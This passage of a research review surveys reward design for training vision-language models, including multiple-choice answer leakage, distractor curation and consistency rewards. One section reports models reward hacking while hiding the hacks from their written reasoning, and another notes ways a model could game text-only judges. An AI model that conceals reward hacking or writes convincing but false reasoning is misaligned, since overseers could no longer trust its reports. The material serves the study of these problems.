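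These rates cover only the questions that a model got right with the normal options and wrong with "none of the above". In about half of these failures, the model worked out an answer and then chose a listed option that contradicted it. The selection inflates the 50%, because any response in this group whose reasoning still reaches the right answer counts as a mismatch, so the figure doesn't show how often models contradict themselves overall.

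The models also tended to choose the letter that had been correct before the change. On MMMU they did so 31% to 43% of the time. This is weak evidence of a habit, since random errors on four-option questions would produce a rate of roughly 25% to 33%. On MMLU-Pro the rate was 29% to 36%, while chance would give only about 10%. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models may have seen the test questions in training and remembered the letters.

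Removing the options works for only about half of the questions. "Which of the following statements is true?", for example, makes no sense without a list. After filtering out questions like this, Liu and colleagues kept 44% of MMMU and 49% of a sample of MMLU-Pro. Every model was less accurate on the remaining questions without the options. Some of that drop would occur even if the options gave nothing away, because producing an answer is harder than recognising one.

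### Training on multiple-choice questions

Liu and colleagues then trained two vision-language models with GRPO on about 5,000 multiple-choice questions from ViRL, a public training set, and tested the models with and without answer options. The table gives percent accuracy before and after training.

| Model | Test | With options | Without options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MMMU | 51.6 → 56.4 | 21.4 → 17.1 |
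| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MMLU-Pro | 53.4 → 53.6 | 27.6 → 27.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | MMMU | 46.6 → 50.9 | 11.8 → 11.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | MMLU-Pro | 39.5 → 47.4 | 21.1 → 20.4 |

In Liu and colleagues' table, gains from this training on multiple-choice questions did not carry over to open-ended answering. The smaller model gained 7.9 points on MMLU-Pro with options, but none of that gain appeared when it had to produce the answers itself. Liu and colleagues conclude that the training harms open-ended answering, which the table shows less reliably. The only clear loss is the larger model's 4.3-point fall on MMMU, which amounts to about 17 of the roughly 400 questions that remain usable without their options. The other three losses are below one point.

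Part of a model's gain on multiple-choice questions may come from getting used to the layout. In *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) wrote the same options in 48 ways, varying the labels (A, a, 1 or I), the punctuation after them and the separator between options. They also rotated the order of the options so that a preference for one position would not affect the result. On V*Bench, a test of fine visual detail, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B ranged from 72.7% to 81.7% depending only on the layout. One cause is that some models read "(A" as a single token, so the bare letter they should output never appears in the question. The 9-point range is larger than any gain in the table above, although the tests differ.

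### Rewriting the questions

Liu and colleagues' remedy, ReVeL (Rewrite and Verify by LLM), turns multiple-choice questions into questions that a checker can still grade. A rule first picks out questions with numeric answers. A language model then sorts the rest into three groups, each with its own rewriting prompt.

| Route | Example of a question | Rewritten answer key | How the checker grades it | Share of MMMU |
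|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric | Performance and power of a refrigeration system | 4.87, 30.8 (the question states the units) | Compares the numbers | 31% |
| Keyword | Manufacturer of the vehicle in the picture | BMW, or a listed variant of the name | Looks for an accepted variant | 34% |
| True/false per option | What a car will do next, with five descriptions | True, False, False, False, False | Compares the two lists | 18% |
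| Open answer | Goya's professional position when he painted a work | Working as the court painter to the king of Spain | Asks a language model | 17% |

Rules can grade between 70% and 96% of the questions in the four benchmarks that Liu and colleagues rewrote. A mixed checker, which uses rules for those questions and a language model for the rest, was right on 98.5% of a sample of 600 responses, compared with 97.3% for a language model grading everything. The mixed checker accepted 0.3% of wrong answers, and the language model accepted 2.0%. J, the share of the intended signal that survives the checker's errors, was 0.965 for the mixed checker and 0.944 for the language model. On MMMU alone, the mixed checker did slightly worse, rejecting 6.8% of right answers while the language model rejected none. Most of the mixed checker's errors come from answers that can be written in many ways, such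 as a range of numbers.

The main training experiment again used the ViRL questions. The scores below are averages over MMMU, MMLU-Pro, EMMA (physics and chemistry problems with images) and MME-RealWorld (questions about detailed real-world images).

| Training questions | 7B, with options | 7B, rewritten | 3B, with options | 3B, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 43.7 | 28.5 | 36.6 | 21.3 |
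| Multiple choice | 47.8 | 24.7 | 40.5 | 19.7 |
| Multiple choice plus ViRL's own open questions | 47.8 | 29.5 | 41.8 | 21.8 |
| Rewritten by ReVeL | 46.8 | 34.0 | 40.7 | 28.0 |

Scores on the rewritten questions are not comparable with the earlier scores, for which the options were simply removed, because rewriting changes the questions and keeps some that make no sense without their options. The untrained 7B model scores 31.9 on MMMU after rewriting and 21.4 when the options are simply removed.

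In Liu and colleagues' experiments, training on rewritten questions raised scores on rewritten tests by 5.5 points for the larger model and 6.7 for the smaller one. The advantage over multiple-choice training was larger, at 9.3 and 8.3 points, because multiple-choice training lowered these scores. On tests with options, training on rewritten questions lowered the larger model's score by one point and did not lower the smaller model's.

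### Does the gain come from the format?

ReVeL used the same procedure to rewrite the training and test questions, so a model could improve by learning ReVeL's answer format without getting better at open questions in general.

The true/false lists seem the most likely to give away answers. They make up half of the rewritten EMMA questions, and the smaller model's largest gain was on EMMA, from 5.7 to 18.6. The original questions have a single right option, so each list's answer key contains exactly one "True". When Liu and colleagues rewrote MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU, in this form, 63% to 86% of untrained models' wrong responses marked more than one statement as true. A model that learns to mark only one can treat the list as a multiple-choice question, which raises its chance of guessing a five-item list correctly from 1 in 32 to 1 in 5. Shao and colleagues avoided the problem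 in their satellite-image questions by varying how many of the listed answers were false.

The lists can't explain all of the gains, however. Without EMMA, the average gain on rewritten questions is still 5.0 points for the larger model and 4.6 for the smaller one. On MME-RealWorld, where lists make up only 13% of the questions, the gains are 6.0 and 5.3.

ViRL's own open questions offer another check, since ReVeL did not write them. Adding them to the multiple-choice questions raised scores on the rewritten tests by 4.8 and 2.1 points over multiple-choice training alone. The models still ended only 1.0 and 0.5 points above their untrained scores, because the multiple-choice questions pulled the scores down. The small net gain is therefore only weak evidence that practice at answering without options is not enough.

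The models trained on rewritten questions showed some evidence of broader learning. They improved by 3.1 and 4.1 points on tests with options, a format that most of their training questions lacked. But Liu and colleagues did not run a control with random or format-only rewards.

Some of the six points probably come from familiarity with the format, but these experiments can't show how many. A simple test would be to run the trained models on VisualSimpleQA, whose questions originally had no options. Liu and colleagues used it to measure the effect of adding options but didn't run their trained models on it.

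### Developers who avoid multiple choice

*Kimi k1.5* (2025), the report on a model trained on text and images, describes removing multiple-choice, true/false and proof questions from the reinforcement learning data because a model can reach the right answer through wrong reasoning. For other general questions, the team asked a model to guess the answer without reasoning and removed any question it got right within eight attempts. Eight random guesses at a four-option question include the right answer about 90% of the time, so this filter would have removed most multiple-choice questions anyway.

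ByteDance instead converted multiple-choice science and mathematics questions into fill-in-the-blank or short-answer ones to eliminate guessing, according to *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025). It also modified some mathematics problems so that their answers were whole numbers, which are easier to check. For a more recent vision-language model, *Youtu-VL* (2026) filtered out multiple-choice and true/false questions, also to eliminate guessing.

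Anyone who relies on public data would lose much of it by removing multiple-choice questions. These questions make up 43% of the training data for Mixed-R1, 45% for VL-Rethinker and 80% for R1-OneVision, three open vision-language models that Liu and colleagues used for comparison.

### The case for keeping the options

Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, argue that converting multiple-choice questions to open-ended ones discards useful wrong options. Experts often write these options, known as distractors, to match common misconceptions. A model that makes one of these mistakes picks the matching distractor and gets no reward, so training corrects that specific error. Conversion can also change what a question means. The paper's experiments use only text.

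They divide lucky answers into two parts. If a response's reasoning is flawed, the probability that it still picks the right option is

(1 − λ)s + λ/n

Here n is the number of options, λ is the weight of random guessing, and s is how strongly the model favours the right option for other reasons, most often because the wrong options are easy to eliminate. Multiplying the result by the share of responses with flawed reasoning gives the share of all responses that earn an undeserved reward.

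Suppose that λ is 0.5 and s is 0.6. With four options, flawed reasoning earns the reward 42.5% of the time. Ten options reduce this to 35%. Keeping four options but making the distractors more tempting, so that s falls to 0.2, reduces it to 22.5%. Adding options only reduces the guessing term, so it can't help much when the wrong options are obviously wrong. Guo and colleagues do not estimate λ and s separately, so the formula helps organise the problem but does not provide a measurement.

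### When training and testing use different numbers of options

To see how much the number of options matters, Guo and colleagues took 9,417 ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro and randomly deleted distractors to make versions with two, four, six and eight options. They trained two models on each version, including the original, and tested every trained model on all five. The table shows the extremes, in percent.

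| Training questions | Llama-3.1-8B, 2-option test | Llama-3.1-8B, 10-option test | Qwen2-7B, 2-option test | Qwen2-7B, 10-option test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 options | 80.3 | 52.4 | 77.6 | 46.7 |
| 10 options | 77.0 | 58.6 | 68.7 | 50.1 |

Models did best when training and test questions had the same or a similar number of options, and training with too few options generally hurt more than training with too many. A 14-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. One reason is that models trained on two options chose A and B too often on ten-option questions, even though the right answers were spread evenly from A to J.

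More options made the reward more accurate. In 400 sampled responses, judged by DeepSeek-V3.1 and checked by people, the share that earned a reward despite flawed reasoning was 24.1% with two options and 9.5% with ten. But the more accurate reward did not reliably produce a better model. Llama's average score across all five tests was 63.1 after training with two options and 65.8 after training with ten, while Qwen2's was 58.9 and 58.8. This fits the theory that noise mostly slows training as long as J stays positive.

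If developers don't know what format their users or tests will have, they can train on questions with different numbers of options. Both models came within half a point of the best single version, on average, when they trained on an equal mixture of all five.

### Weak and strong distractors

In another experiment, Guo and colleagues kept the number of options at two and changed only the quality of the distractor. The model first answered each question eight times. They defined a distractor's strength as its share of the wrong answers, so one chosen in three of four wrong answers had a strength of 0.75. They then kept the right answer and either the strongest, the weakest or a random distractor. After training, they tested the models on ten-option questions.

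| Distractor kept for training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 49.4 | 39.9 |
| Random | 52.4 | 46.7 |
| Strongest | 53.2 | 47.0 |

A blind guess succeeds half the time in all three cases, so guessing alone can't explain the differences. Guo and colleagues conclude that strong distractors make two-option training effective, but their results are better evidence that weak distractors do harm. Compared with a random distractor, the weakest one lowered scores by 3.1 and 6.8 points, while the strongest raised them by only 0.8 and 0.3. With 1,413 test questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so those small gains could be due to random variation.

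The reason weak distractors do harm is less clear. They may reward flawed reasoning more often, as the formula predicts, but they also make the questions easier. During training with the weakest distractors, the models soon answered many questions correctly in every sampled response, and a group of responses that are all correct produces no update. Their responses also became shorter. This experiment does not separate the effect of rewarding flawed reasoning from the effect of having too few groups with both correct and incorrect responses.

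### Improving the distractors in rounds

Guo and colleagues turned these findings into a method called iterative distractor curation. The model answers a question repeatedly, and the method drops distractors that the model never chooses. A generator, by default Qwen2.5-32B, writes replacements, and the method keeps those that the model sometimes chooses. Once every distractor slot is filled, each further round writes one new distractor, which replaces the weakest existing one if it is stronger. After seven rounds, the method selects the version with the most working distractors, breaking ties in favor of the version that the model answers correctly least often. The process takes less than a tenth of the total computing time.

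They tested it by training on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and comparing it with three ways of removing the options. The scores are averages over five medical tests.

| Training questions | Qwen2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 39.39 | 48.63 |
| Original options | 40.89 | 49.45 |
| Options removed from every question | 40.83 | 50.46 |
| Options removed, unsuitable questions dropped | 40.89 | 50.91 |
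| Rewritten by a language model | 40.36 | 50.49 |
| Curated distractors | 42.62 | 51.90 |

The reported gains of 3.23 and 3.27 points are over the untrained models. Training on the original options is a fairer baseline for measuring what better distractors add, and the gains over that are 1.73 and 2.45 points. The lead over the best conversion method is 1.73 points for Qwen2 and 0.99 for Llama. The conversions beat the original options on Llama by about 1.0 to 1.5 points, so the table is not evidence against removing options from ordinary multiple-choice questions.

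Four of the five tests are multiple choice, which also favours a method that keeps the options. Guo and colleagues describe the fifth, PubMedQA, as a short-answer test, though its only answers are yes, no and maybe. On PubMedQA, curated distractors beat every conversion with Qwen2 but lost to all of them with Llama.

A separate set of three repeated runs should show whether the gains are stable, but its averages for training on the original options, 39.33 and 48.59, are almost exactly the untrained scores in the table above and well below the trained ones. The repeats therefore confirm a gain over something close to the untrained model, and the smaller gain over ordinary training in medicine is less certain. There is some support from law, where a 14-billion-parameter model tested on about 100 questions averaged 68.3% over three runs with the original options and 71.1% with curated ones.

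Choosing distractors by how often the model picks them can favour options that are actually correct, and the model would then be penalised for a right answer. In an analysis of 5,000 questions, the generator produced at least one option equivalent to the right answer for 4.4% of them, such as "thiamine" where the key was "vitamin B1". A language model screens these out, but it is told to flag only options with exactly the same meaning, so a different answer that is also correct could pass. The risk is probably greater for images, where two descriptions of the same scene can both be true.

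### Clues in how the options are written

Even a tempting distractor can be recognizable as wrong from its length or wording. *OmniReasoner* (2026), which presents a model that answers questions about long videos with sound, tries to prevent this when converting open questions into four-option ones. The language model that writes the options is instructed to keep all four within 10% to 15% of each other in length, and never to make the right answer the longest or the shortest. Another language model then tries to answer without the video, and the questions it solves with high confidence are discarded.

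The rule that the right answer should be neither the longest nor the shortest option creates another clue. If the writer always follows it, the right answer to a four-option question is one of the two middle-length options, and a guess between them succeeds half the time instead of a quarter. A language model that sees each question once is unlikely to discover this, but one trained with reinforcement learning could, because the training rewards whatever works across thousands of questions.

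A better screen would be a guesser that also learns from many questions. *MedQA-MM* (2026) describes one that is given the options and some information about their source, but neither the question nor the image. Its inputs include where each option ranks by length and whether it contains numbers or absolute words. If a guesser like this beats chance on new questions, the options contain a pattern that training could reward a model for using.

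### What would settle the disagreement

Liu and colleagues recommend the opposite remedy from Guo and colleagues, but their results largely agree. Both found that models adapt to the format of the training questions and lose some of the benefit when the format changes. They also agree that ordinary multiple-choice questions reward flawed reasoning too often. Each remedy did best on tests that mostly shared its format. Liu and colleagues compared rewritten questions only with questions that kept their original options. Guo and colleagues compared rewritten questions with ones that had improved options, but without images and almost entirely on multiple-choice tests.

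Performance on open questions matters more for most uses of a vision-language model, because people who ask about a photograph rarely supply a list of answers. The evidence so far therefore favours rewriting multiple-choice questions as open ones wherever a checker can grade the answers reliably. Curated distractors look most useful for questions that make no sense without options.

A matched test would start with image questions that work both with and without options. Researchers would train the same model separately on the questions with their original options, with curated distractors, and rewritten as open questions, keeping the number of questions and sampled responses the same. They would also include a control run with random rewards. They would then test each trained model on multiple-choice questions with varying numbers of options and label styles, and on open questions from a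 source not used in the rewriting. The differences so far are often only one or two points, so each version would need several runs.

The test would also have to measure how likely the model is to pick each distractor with and without the image. A distractor that the model is likely to pick only when the image is missing is useful, because the model needs the image to rule it out. If the model is just as likely to pick it with the image, the distractor might expose a real error of perception or be a second correct answer, and a person would have to check which.

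## Right answers reached by wrong reasoning

A vision-language model was asked whether a traffic cone or a trailer was closer to the camera. It reasoned that the trailer was closer, then answered "traffic cone". The answer was right, so a checker that reads only the final choice would give it the full reward. *CORA* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes this response and several like it. Liu and colleagues provoked such contradictions by replacing the right option with "none of the above", but the contradictions also occur on ordinary questions. Reasoning can also be wrong but consistent with the answer, as when a model misreads the picture and the error leads it to an option that happens to be correct.

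In *Enhancing the Outcome Reward-based RL Training of MLLMs with Self-Consistency Sampling*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) took 100 correct multiple-choice answers by Qwen2.5-VL-7B from each of six benchmarks and compared the reasoning by hand with published solutions. On average, 25 of every 100 answers had faulty reasoning. The number was 11 for ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, and 64 for MathVision, a set of competition mathematics problems.

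Guessing could account for most of the model's 24.1% score on MathVision, since a blind guess among five options is right 20% of the time. A model that reasons validly on 5% of the questions and guesses on the rest would score 24%, and about four in five of its correct answers would be guesses.

### Does training make it worse?

Wang and colleagues trained the model on Geometry3K, a set of about 2,100 geometry problems with diagrams, once with answer options and once without. Accuracy rose by 5.6 points with options and by 12.0 without. They attribute the difference to rewards for faulty reasoning. Guessing may also explain part of it, if they tested each model in the format it had trained on. With four options, guessing gets a quarter of the unsolved problems right, so a 12-point rise in the share that the model solves would appear as a 9-point gain, which would explain about 3 of the 6.4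 points between the two results.

Open questions have this problem too. Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Prioritizing the Best*, trained the same model with GRPO on ViRL, which mixes multiple-choice and open questions. A judge model marked a response inconsistent if its reasoning reached a different conclusion from its final answer. Training raised the inconsistency rate from 5.9% to 20.4% on multiple-choice questions and from 1.8% to 14.7% on open ones.

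Accuracy across five benchmarks rose from 49.0% to 53.6% in that run. When Jia and colleagues counted only correct answers that agreed with their reasoning, the score barely moved, from 47.3% to 47.4%. Nearly all of the gain was an increase in correct answers that the reasoning did not support. The stricter score had peaked at about 51% after 20 to 30 training steps and then declined, so stopping early would have produced a more reliable model.

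The inconsistency rate rises more in some runs than in others. The main run ended at 19% overall, while another run on the same data ended at 8.2%, a difference that Jia and colleagues do not explain. Training on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems without images, even lowered the rate from 5.0% to 3.4% and raised accuracy by 2.8 points. GSM8K answers are numbers, which are hard to guess, so the model may gain less from giving an answer that ignores its reasoning, but the two datasets differ in too many ways to isolate the cause.

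Cao and colleagues found the same drift in four Qwen models, using about 719,000 responses from early, middle and late training. The inconsistency rate was lower on perception questions than on mathematics and puzzles. When the reasoning and the answer disagreed, the answer was right more often than the reasoning's conclusion. The models must therefore sometimes have reached the right answer in a way that their written reasoning did not show.

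### How Self-Consistency Sampling works

If a model's reasoning determines its answer, restarting from most of that reasoning should lead to the same answer every time, but the answers should vary if the model guesses at the end. Wang and colleagues tested this on four datasets by cutting responses short at different points and letting the model finish each one four times. The model frequently chose different options after the same beginning.

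Their method, Self-Consistency Sampling, turns this test into a reward:

1. The model writes a full response, and the checker scores its answer and format as usual.
2. The training program keeps the first part of the reasoning, typically 80%, and discards the rest.
3. The program adds a little random noise to the image, and the model finishes the reasoning from the cut. This happens several times, typically four, with a different noise strength each time.
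4. The program counts the different answers among these continuations and adds a consistency reward:

consistency reward = c × (N − number of different answers) ÷ N

Here N is the number of continuations and c sets the weight of the reward. With four continuations, the reward is 0.75c if all the answers agree, 0.5c if there are two different answers, and 0 if all four differ. A model that guesses evenly among four options would give 2.7 different answers on average and earn about 0.32c. The noise is meant to expose answers that depend on a fragile reading of the image.

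### What the consistency reward assumes

The method assumes that correct reasoning leads to one answer and faulty reasoning leads to several. Wang and colleagues tested the first half. They took 100 correctly reasoned responses from each benchmark, removed only the final answer, and had the model complete each one four times. The average number of different answers was between 1.0 and 1.1. They report no matching test for faulty reasoning.

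The second half fails when the mistake comes early. If a model miscounts five chairs as six in its first sentence, every continuation starts from six and probably ends at the same wrong total. The response then earns the full 0.75c. Noise in the image is unlikely to help, because the wrong number is already in the text.

In the published algorithm, a response gets the consistency reward whether or not its answer is correct. This matters most when every response in a group is wrong. Plain GRPO would get no training signal from that group, but the consistency reward favours the responses whose continuations agree most, so training can reinforce a consistent mistake. A model could also raise its reward by naming an option before the cut, so that the continuations repeat it. Wang and colleagues do not report whether this happened.

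The algorithm also compares the continuations only with each other, not with the original answer. Suppose all four continuations of the traffic-cone response had ended in "trailer". Because they agree with each other, the original response would earn the full consistency reward as well as the reward for its correct answer, even though the continuations contradict that answer.

### Gains that depend on the algorithm

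Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 16,000 multiple-choice questions with images, using four reinforcement learning algorithms. The table shows average accuracy on the multiple-choice questions of six benchmarks. The model scored 54.9% before this training.

| Algorithm | Plain training | With Self-Consistency Sampling | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 57.8 | 65.5 | 7.7 |
| REINFORCE++ | 60.9 | 62.9 | 2.0 |
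| REINFORCE++-baseline | 61.3 | 63.0 | 1.7 |
| GRPO | 63.6 | 64.5 | 0.9 |

The 7.7-point gain came with RLOO, which compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others in its group. Plain RLOO had scored lowest of the four algorithms, so the method had the most room to improve it. The best result in the table is only 1.9 points above plain GRPO.

The smaller gains are less certain. The gain with REINFORCE++ shrinks from 2.0 points to 0.2 without ScienceQA. With GRPO, six combinations of cut point and number of continuations scored between 63.2% and 64.5%, and the reported gain uses the best of them. Wang and colleagues repeated the runs with their method three times and got similar scores, but they report no repeated runs of plain training for comparison. Their method also lengthened an RLOO training run by 38%, from 12.5 to 17.2 hours, although they call the extra computation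 negligible in the abstract.

Reasoning improved less than accuracy. People found faulty reasoning in 150 of 600 correct answers (25.0%) from the untrained model and 127 of 600 (21.2%) from the model trained with the method. Because the comparison is with an untrained model, some of the drop could come from ordinary training rather than the method. Chance could also explain the drop, since the standard error of the difference is about 2.2 points.

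### Rewarding agreement between reasoning and answer

Cao and colleagues designed CORA to check directly for the contradiction that Self-Consistency Sampling can miss. They had GPT-5 label whether the reasoning in a response led to its final answer, and used about 90,000 labelled examples to train and test a small text classifier. The classifier takes the question, the reasoning and the answer, but not the image, and outputs the probability that the reasoning supports the answer. It was right on 87% of the test examples overall, with 97% accuracy on puzzles and 81% on mathematics, where it missed about a quarter of the inconsistent responses.

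This probability serves as a second reward. Adding it directly to the correctness reward causes problems late in training, when all the responses in a group are often correct. The rewards then differ only because of consistency, and GRPO magnifies those differences when it divides by the standard deviation. Cao and colleagues therefore calculate one advantage for correctness and format and another for consistency, then add the two with a weight of 0.05 or 0.5 on the second.

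With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, CORA had a lower inconsistency rate than plain GRPO on all five benchmarks, and its accuracy was 0.5 to 4.0 points higher. Inconsistency fell most on PuzzleVQA, a set of visual pattern puzzles, from 16.3% to 3.4%. When Cao and colleagues added the rewards together without separating the advantages, inconsistency on PuzzleVQA fell further, to 0.6%, but accuracy was 1.3 points lower than with CORA.

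CORA did less for small models. On PuzzleVQA, Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy was 51.1% after plain GRPO and 63.4% after CORA, but 99.9% of its responses were still inconsistent. Cao and colleagues suggest that small models often write incomplete or empty reasoning, which leaves the classifier little to assess.

A consistent response, one whose answer follows from its reasoning, can still get both wrong. On MathVision, CORA raised the share of responses that were consistent and correct from 9.1% to 15.5%, and the share that were consistent and wrong from 30.2% to 53.8%. Answers followed from the reasoning more often, but the reasoning was no more likely to be right, since 23% of consistent responses had a correct answer before CORA and 22% did after.

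These MathVision figures need some caution because they imply that 61% of the baseline's responses were inconsistent, while the main results give 15.8%, and Cao and colleagues do not explain the difference. But in the main results, too, accuracy among consistent responses did not improve, going from 27.2% to 26.4%.

### Ranking the correct responses

Jia and colleagues avoid rewarding consistent mistakes by comparing only responses with the right answer. A text-only judge, gpt-oss-20b, reads all the correct responses to a question together and ranks them by the quality of their reasoning, with ties allowed. Each response gets one point for every response ranked below it and half a point for every tie. The program divides this total by the number of other correct responses, subtracts the average score, and adds the result to the usual reward of 1.

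Suppose four of eight responses, A to D, are correct, and the judge ranks A first, B and C tied for second, and D last. Their scores are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Subtracting the average score of 0.5 and adding the usual reward of 1 gives 1.5, 1, 1 and 0.5, while the four wrong responses stay at 0.

| Response | Advantage without ranking | Advantage with ranking |
|---|---|---|
| A | +1.00 | +1.79 |
| B and C | +1.00 | +0.89 |
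| D | +1.00 | 0 |
| Each wrong response | −1.00 | −0.89 |

Training does not make D more likely, even though its answer is correct. If six of the eight responses were correct, the one ranked last among them, without a tie, would fall below the group mean, and training would make it less likely. The ranking can also produce an update when all eight responses are correct, whereas plain GRPO produces none. However, the ranking doesn't show whether even the best response is sound. If all the correct responses to a question are lucky guesses, the most convincing one gets the largest reward.

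### Writing a rubric for each problem

*AutoRubric* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents an earlier method that gives credit for specific steps in the reasoning. The researchers first trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B briefly with ordinary rewards and sampled eight responses to each training problem. If more than three were correct, a text-only model compared them and listed the steps they had in common in a short rubric. The researchers prompted this model to check the calculations and leave out incorrect ones. The method produced rubrics for 67% of 38,870 problems, with an average of 3.5 criteria each. Two graduate students gave 100 of the rubrics an average rating of 4.18 out of 5.

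During training, a judge model determines what share of the criteria a response meets. The reward is a weighted average of this share and the correctness of the answer, so responses with wrong answers can earn partial credit for sound steps.

A step that appears in most correct responses is not necessarily valid, because several responses can share a misreading or a shortcut. The method also needs at least four correct responses out of eight, so it produces no rubrics for the problems the model most often gets wrong, where lucky guesses make up the largest share of correct answers.

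The table shows both methods' results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over the same five benchmarks. "Consistent" is the percentage of all answers that were correct and agreed with their reasoning.

| Training | Accuracy, *Prioritizing the Best* | Consistent | Accuracy, *AutoRubric* | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 47.3 | 49.0 | 45.2 |
| Correct answers only | 53.6 | 47.4 | 53.8 | 47.1 |
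| Judge scores each response separately | 53.8 | 52.3 | 53.1 | 49.4 |
| Judge ranks the correct responses | 55.9 | 54.7 | | |
| Judge applies a rubric for the problem | | | 55.3 | 53.2 |

Both methods improved consistency much more than accuracy. They also worked better than having a judge score each response separately without a rubric, so the ranking and the rubrics helped beyond the use of a judge alone. Ranking calls the judge once per question instead of once per response. The rubric method made each training step about 40% slower than plain training.

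The table does not show which method is better, because the training runs and the consistency measurements differed. Although the untrained model had the same accuracy in both studies, the judge found 1.7% of all the model's answers correct but inconsistent in one study and 3.8% in the other. So any reported inconsistency rate depends partly on the judge. In a manual check of 100 verdicts for *AutoRubric*, over 90% of the responses the judge had flagged were inconsistent, and the judge had flagged over 85% of the inconsistent responses.

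### What a text-only judge misses

These measures also miss most of the faulty reasoning that people find. In their manual check, Wang and colleagues found faulty reasoning in 64% of the untrained model's correct MathVision answers. The judges in the two later studies found contradictions in only about 5% and 18% of the same model's correct answers on that benchmark. The question samples differed, but the gap is large enough to suggest that most faulty reasoning agrees with the answer it leads to.

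The ranking and rubric judges assess more than agreement and can catch a bad calculation or a missing step, but neither is given the image. The judge that scores responses separately is instructed to accept claims that could plausibly come from the image. A response can therefore earn a high score by reasoning coherently from an invented visual detail, a problem that also affects medical answers. Catching such errors would require giving a judge the image, and the judge could misread it too.

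### Misleading captions and planted reasoning

Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, tested whether trained models rely on the image when the text contradicts it. They used five open models that other groups had trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B with reinforcement learning. In the first test, they gave the models a false caption. In one example from the supplementary material, the question is whether a lamp is above a table, and the caption falsely states that it is not. In the second test, they planted the same kind of false claim at the start of the model's own reasoning. Accuracy fell substantially in both tests and recovered somewhat when they added a phrase expressing doubt.

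On mostly spatial questions, models usually answered about as accurately without writing out their reasoning. Zhao and colleagues suppressed the reasoning by inserting a short, uninformative thought before the answer. Across 25 combinations of model and dataset, accuracy rose in 12, fell in 12 and stayed the same in one. The change was less than 2.5 points in all but two.

The models that best resisted the planted reasoning were also the least consistent. This is partly due to the test, because a model that ignores a planted claim and answers from the image looks inconsistent unless it corrects the claim in writing. But these models were also less consistent on the unaltered questions. Closed commercial models had similar weaknesses but were more robust, and they more often acknowledged the misleading text.

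Zhao and colleagues also trained models themselves and found that with more training, the models became more accurate, but their reasoning agreed with their answers less often. Adding misleading captions to the training data made the models more robust but did not stop this decline. Rewarding agreement restored consistency, but combining that reward with the misleading captions made training unstable, and the models risked settling on shortcuts.

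### The risk of rewarding written reasoning

A reward that depends on the written reasoning can change what a model writes without changing how it reaches its answers. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that put pressure on a model's written reasoning. Signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, while terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

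CORA, the ranking method and the rubrics reward agreement or sound steps, so they may not discourage a model in the same way from mentioning its hacks. But the judges for these rewards receive only text, so a model can earn the reward by writing a more convincing account of an answer it reached some other way. Developers can check for this by having people compare a sample of the reasoning with the images, without using the results in the reward.

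## Geometry questions trained without their images

Researchers can find out what images contribute to training by training two copies of the same model, one with the images and one without them (blind training). If blind training raises a benchmark score as much as training with images does, the images added nothing that the benchmark measures, even if the questions look visual.

Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, ran this comparison on Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems with diagrams. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 1,288 questions and tested it on 601 others. Each run lasted 100 steps of GRPO and rewarded only correct answers. The vision encoder stayed frozen, so training changed only the language model. Depending on the run, each training question came with its real diagram, a caption describing the diagram, no image, or a plain gray canvas. A model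 wrote the captions without seeing the questions.

The untrained model scored 17.5% with real test images and 6.8% without images. The table gives the gains over those scores in percentage points, averaged over three runs.

| Trained with | Gain, tested with real images | Share of the real-image gain | Gain, tested with no images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real diagram | 23.8 | 100% | 3.6 |
| Caption | 17.1 | 72% | 3.7 |
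| No image | 13.7 | 57% | 4.4 |
| Gray canvas | 12.5 | 52% | 3.2 |

Blind training recovered about half of the gain at this size and more with a larger model. Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose from 23.5% to 48.3% when trained with real diagrams and to 42.8% when trained with gray canvases, so blind training recovered 78% of the gain. The 78% estimate is based on one run of each kind and has a 95% interval of 64% to 92%.

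Part of the gain from training without images comes from learning to state an answer. The untrained 3B model gave no answer that the extraction program could find for 104 of the 601 questions. But on the other 497, training on gray canvases still produced 51% of the gain from training with real images.

### Using images without having learned from them

The blind-trained models lost most of their gains when tested without the diagrams. To solve a geometry problem, a model has to read the diagram and then work out the answer. Suppose the untrained model reads half of the diagrams correctly and solves 35% of the problems it has read correctly, for a score of 17.5%. If blind training raises that solving rate to 60% but doesn't change how many diagrams the model reads correctly, the score becomes 30%, which is what the gray-canvas runs reached. Without the diagrams, the model has little information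 to reason from, even though it has become better at solving problems.

Removing images at test time therefore shows whether a model's answers depend on them, but not whether the improvement from training came from them. Developers can check that by also training the model without images. A developer who runs only the first test could easily conclude that training had improved the model's visual perception.

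Blind training also needs some correct answers to reward. The untrained 3B model got 9.0% of the test questions right with gray canvases, by luck or because the text contained enough information. At that rate, up to about 38% of groups of five responses would contain both right and wrong answers, which is enough for GRPO to produce updates.

### Blank images, wrong images and missing text

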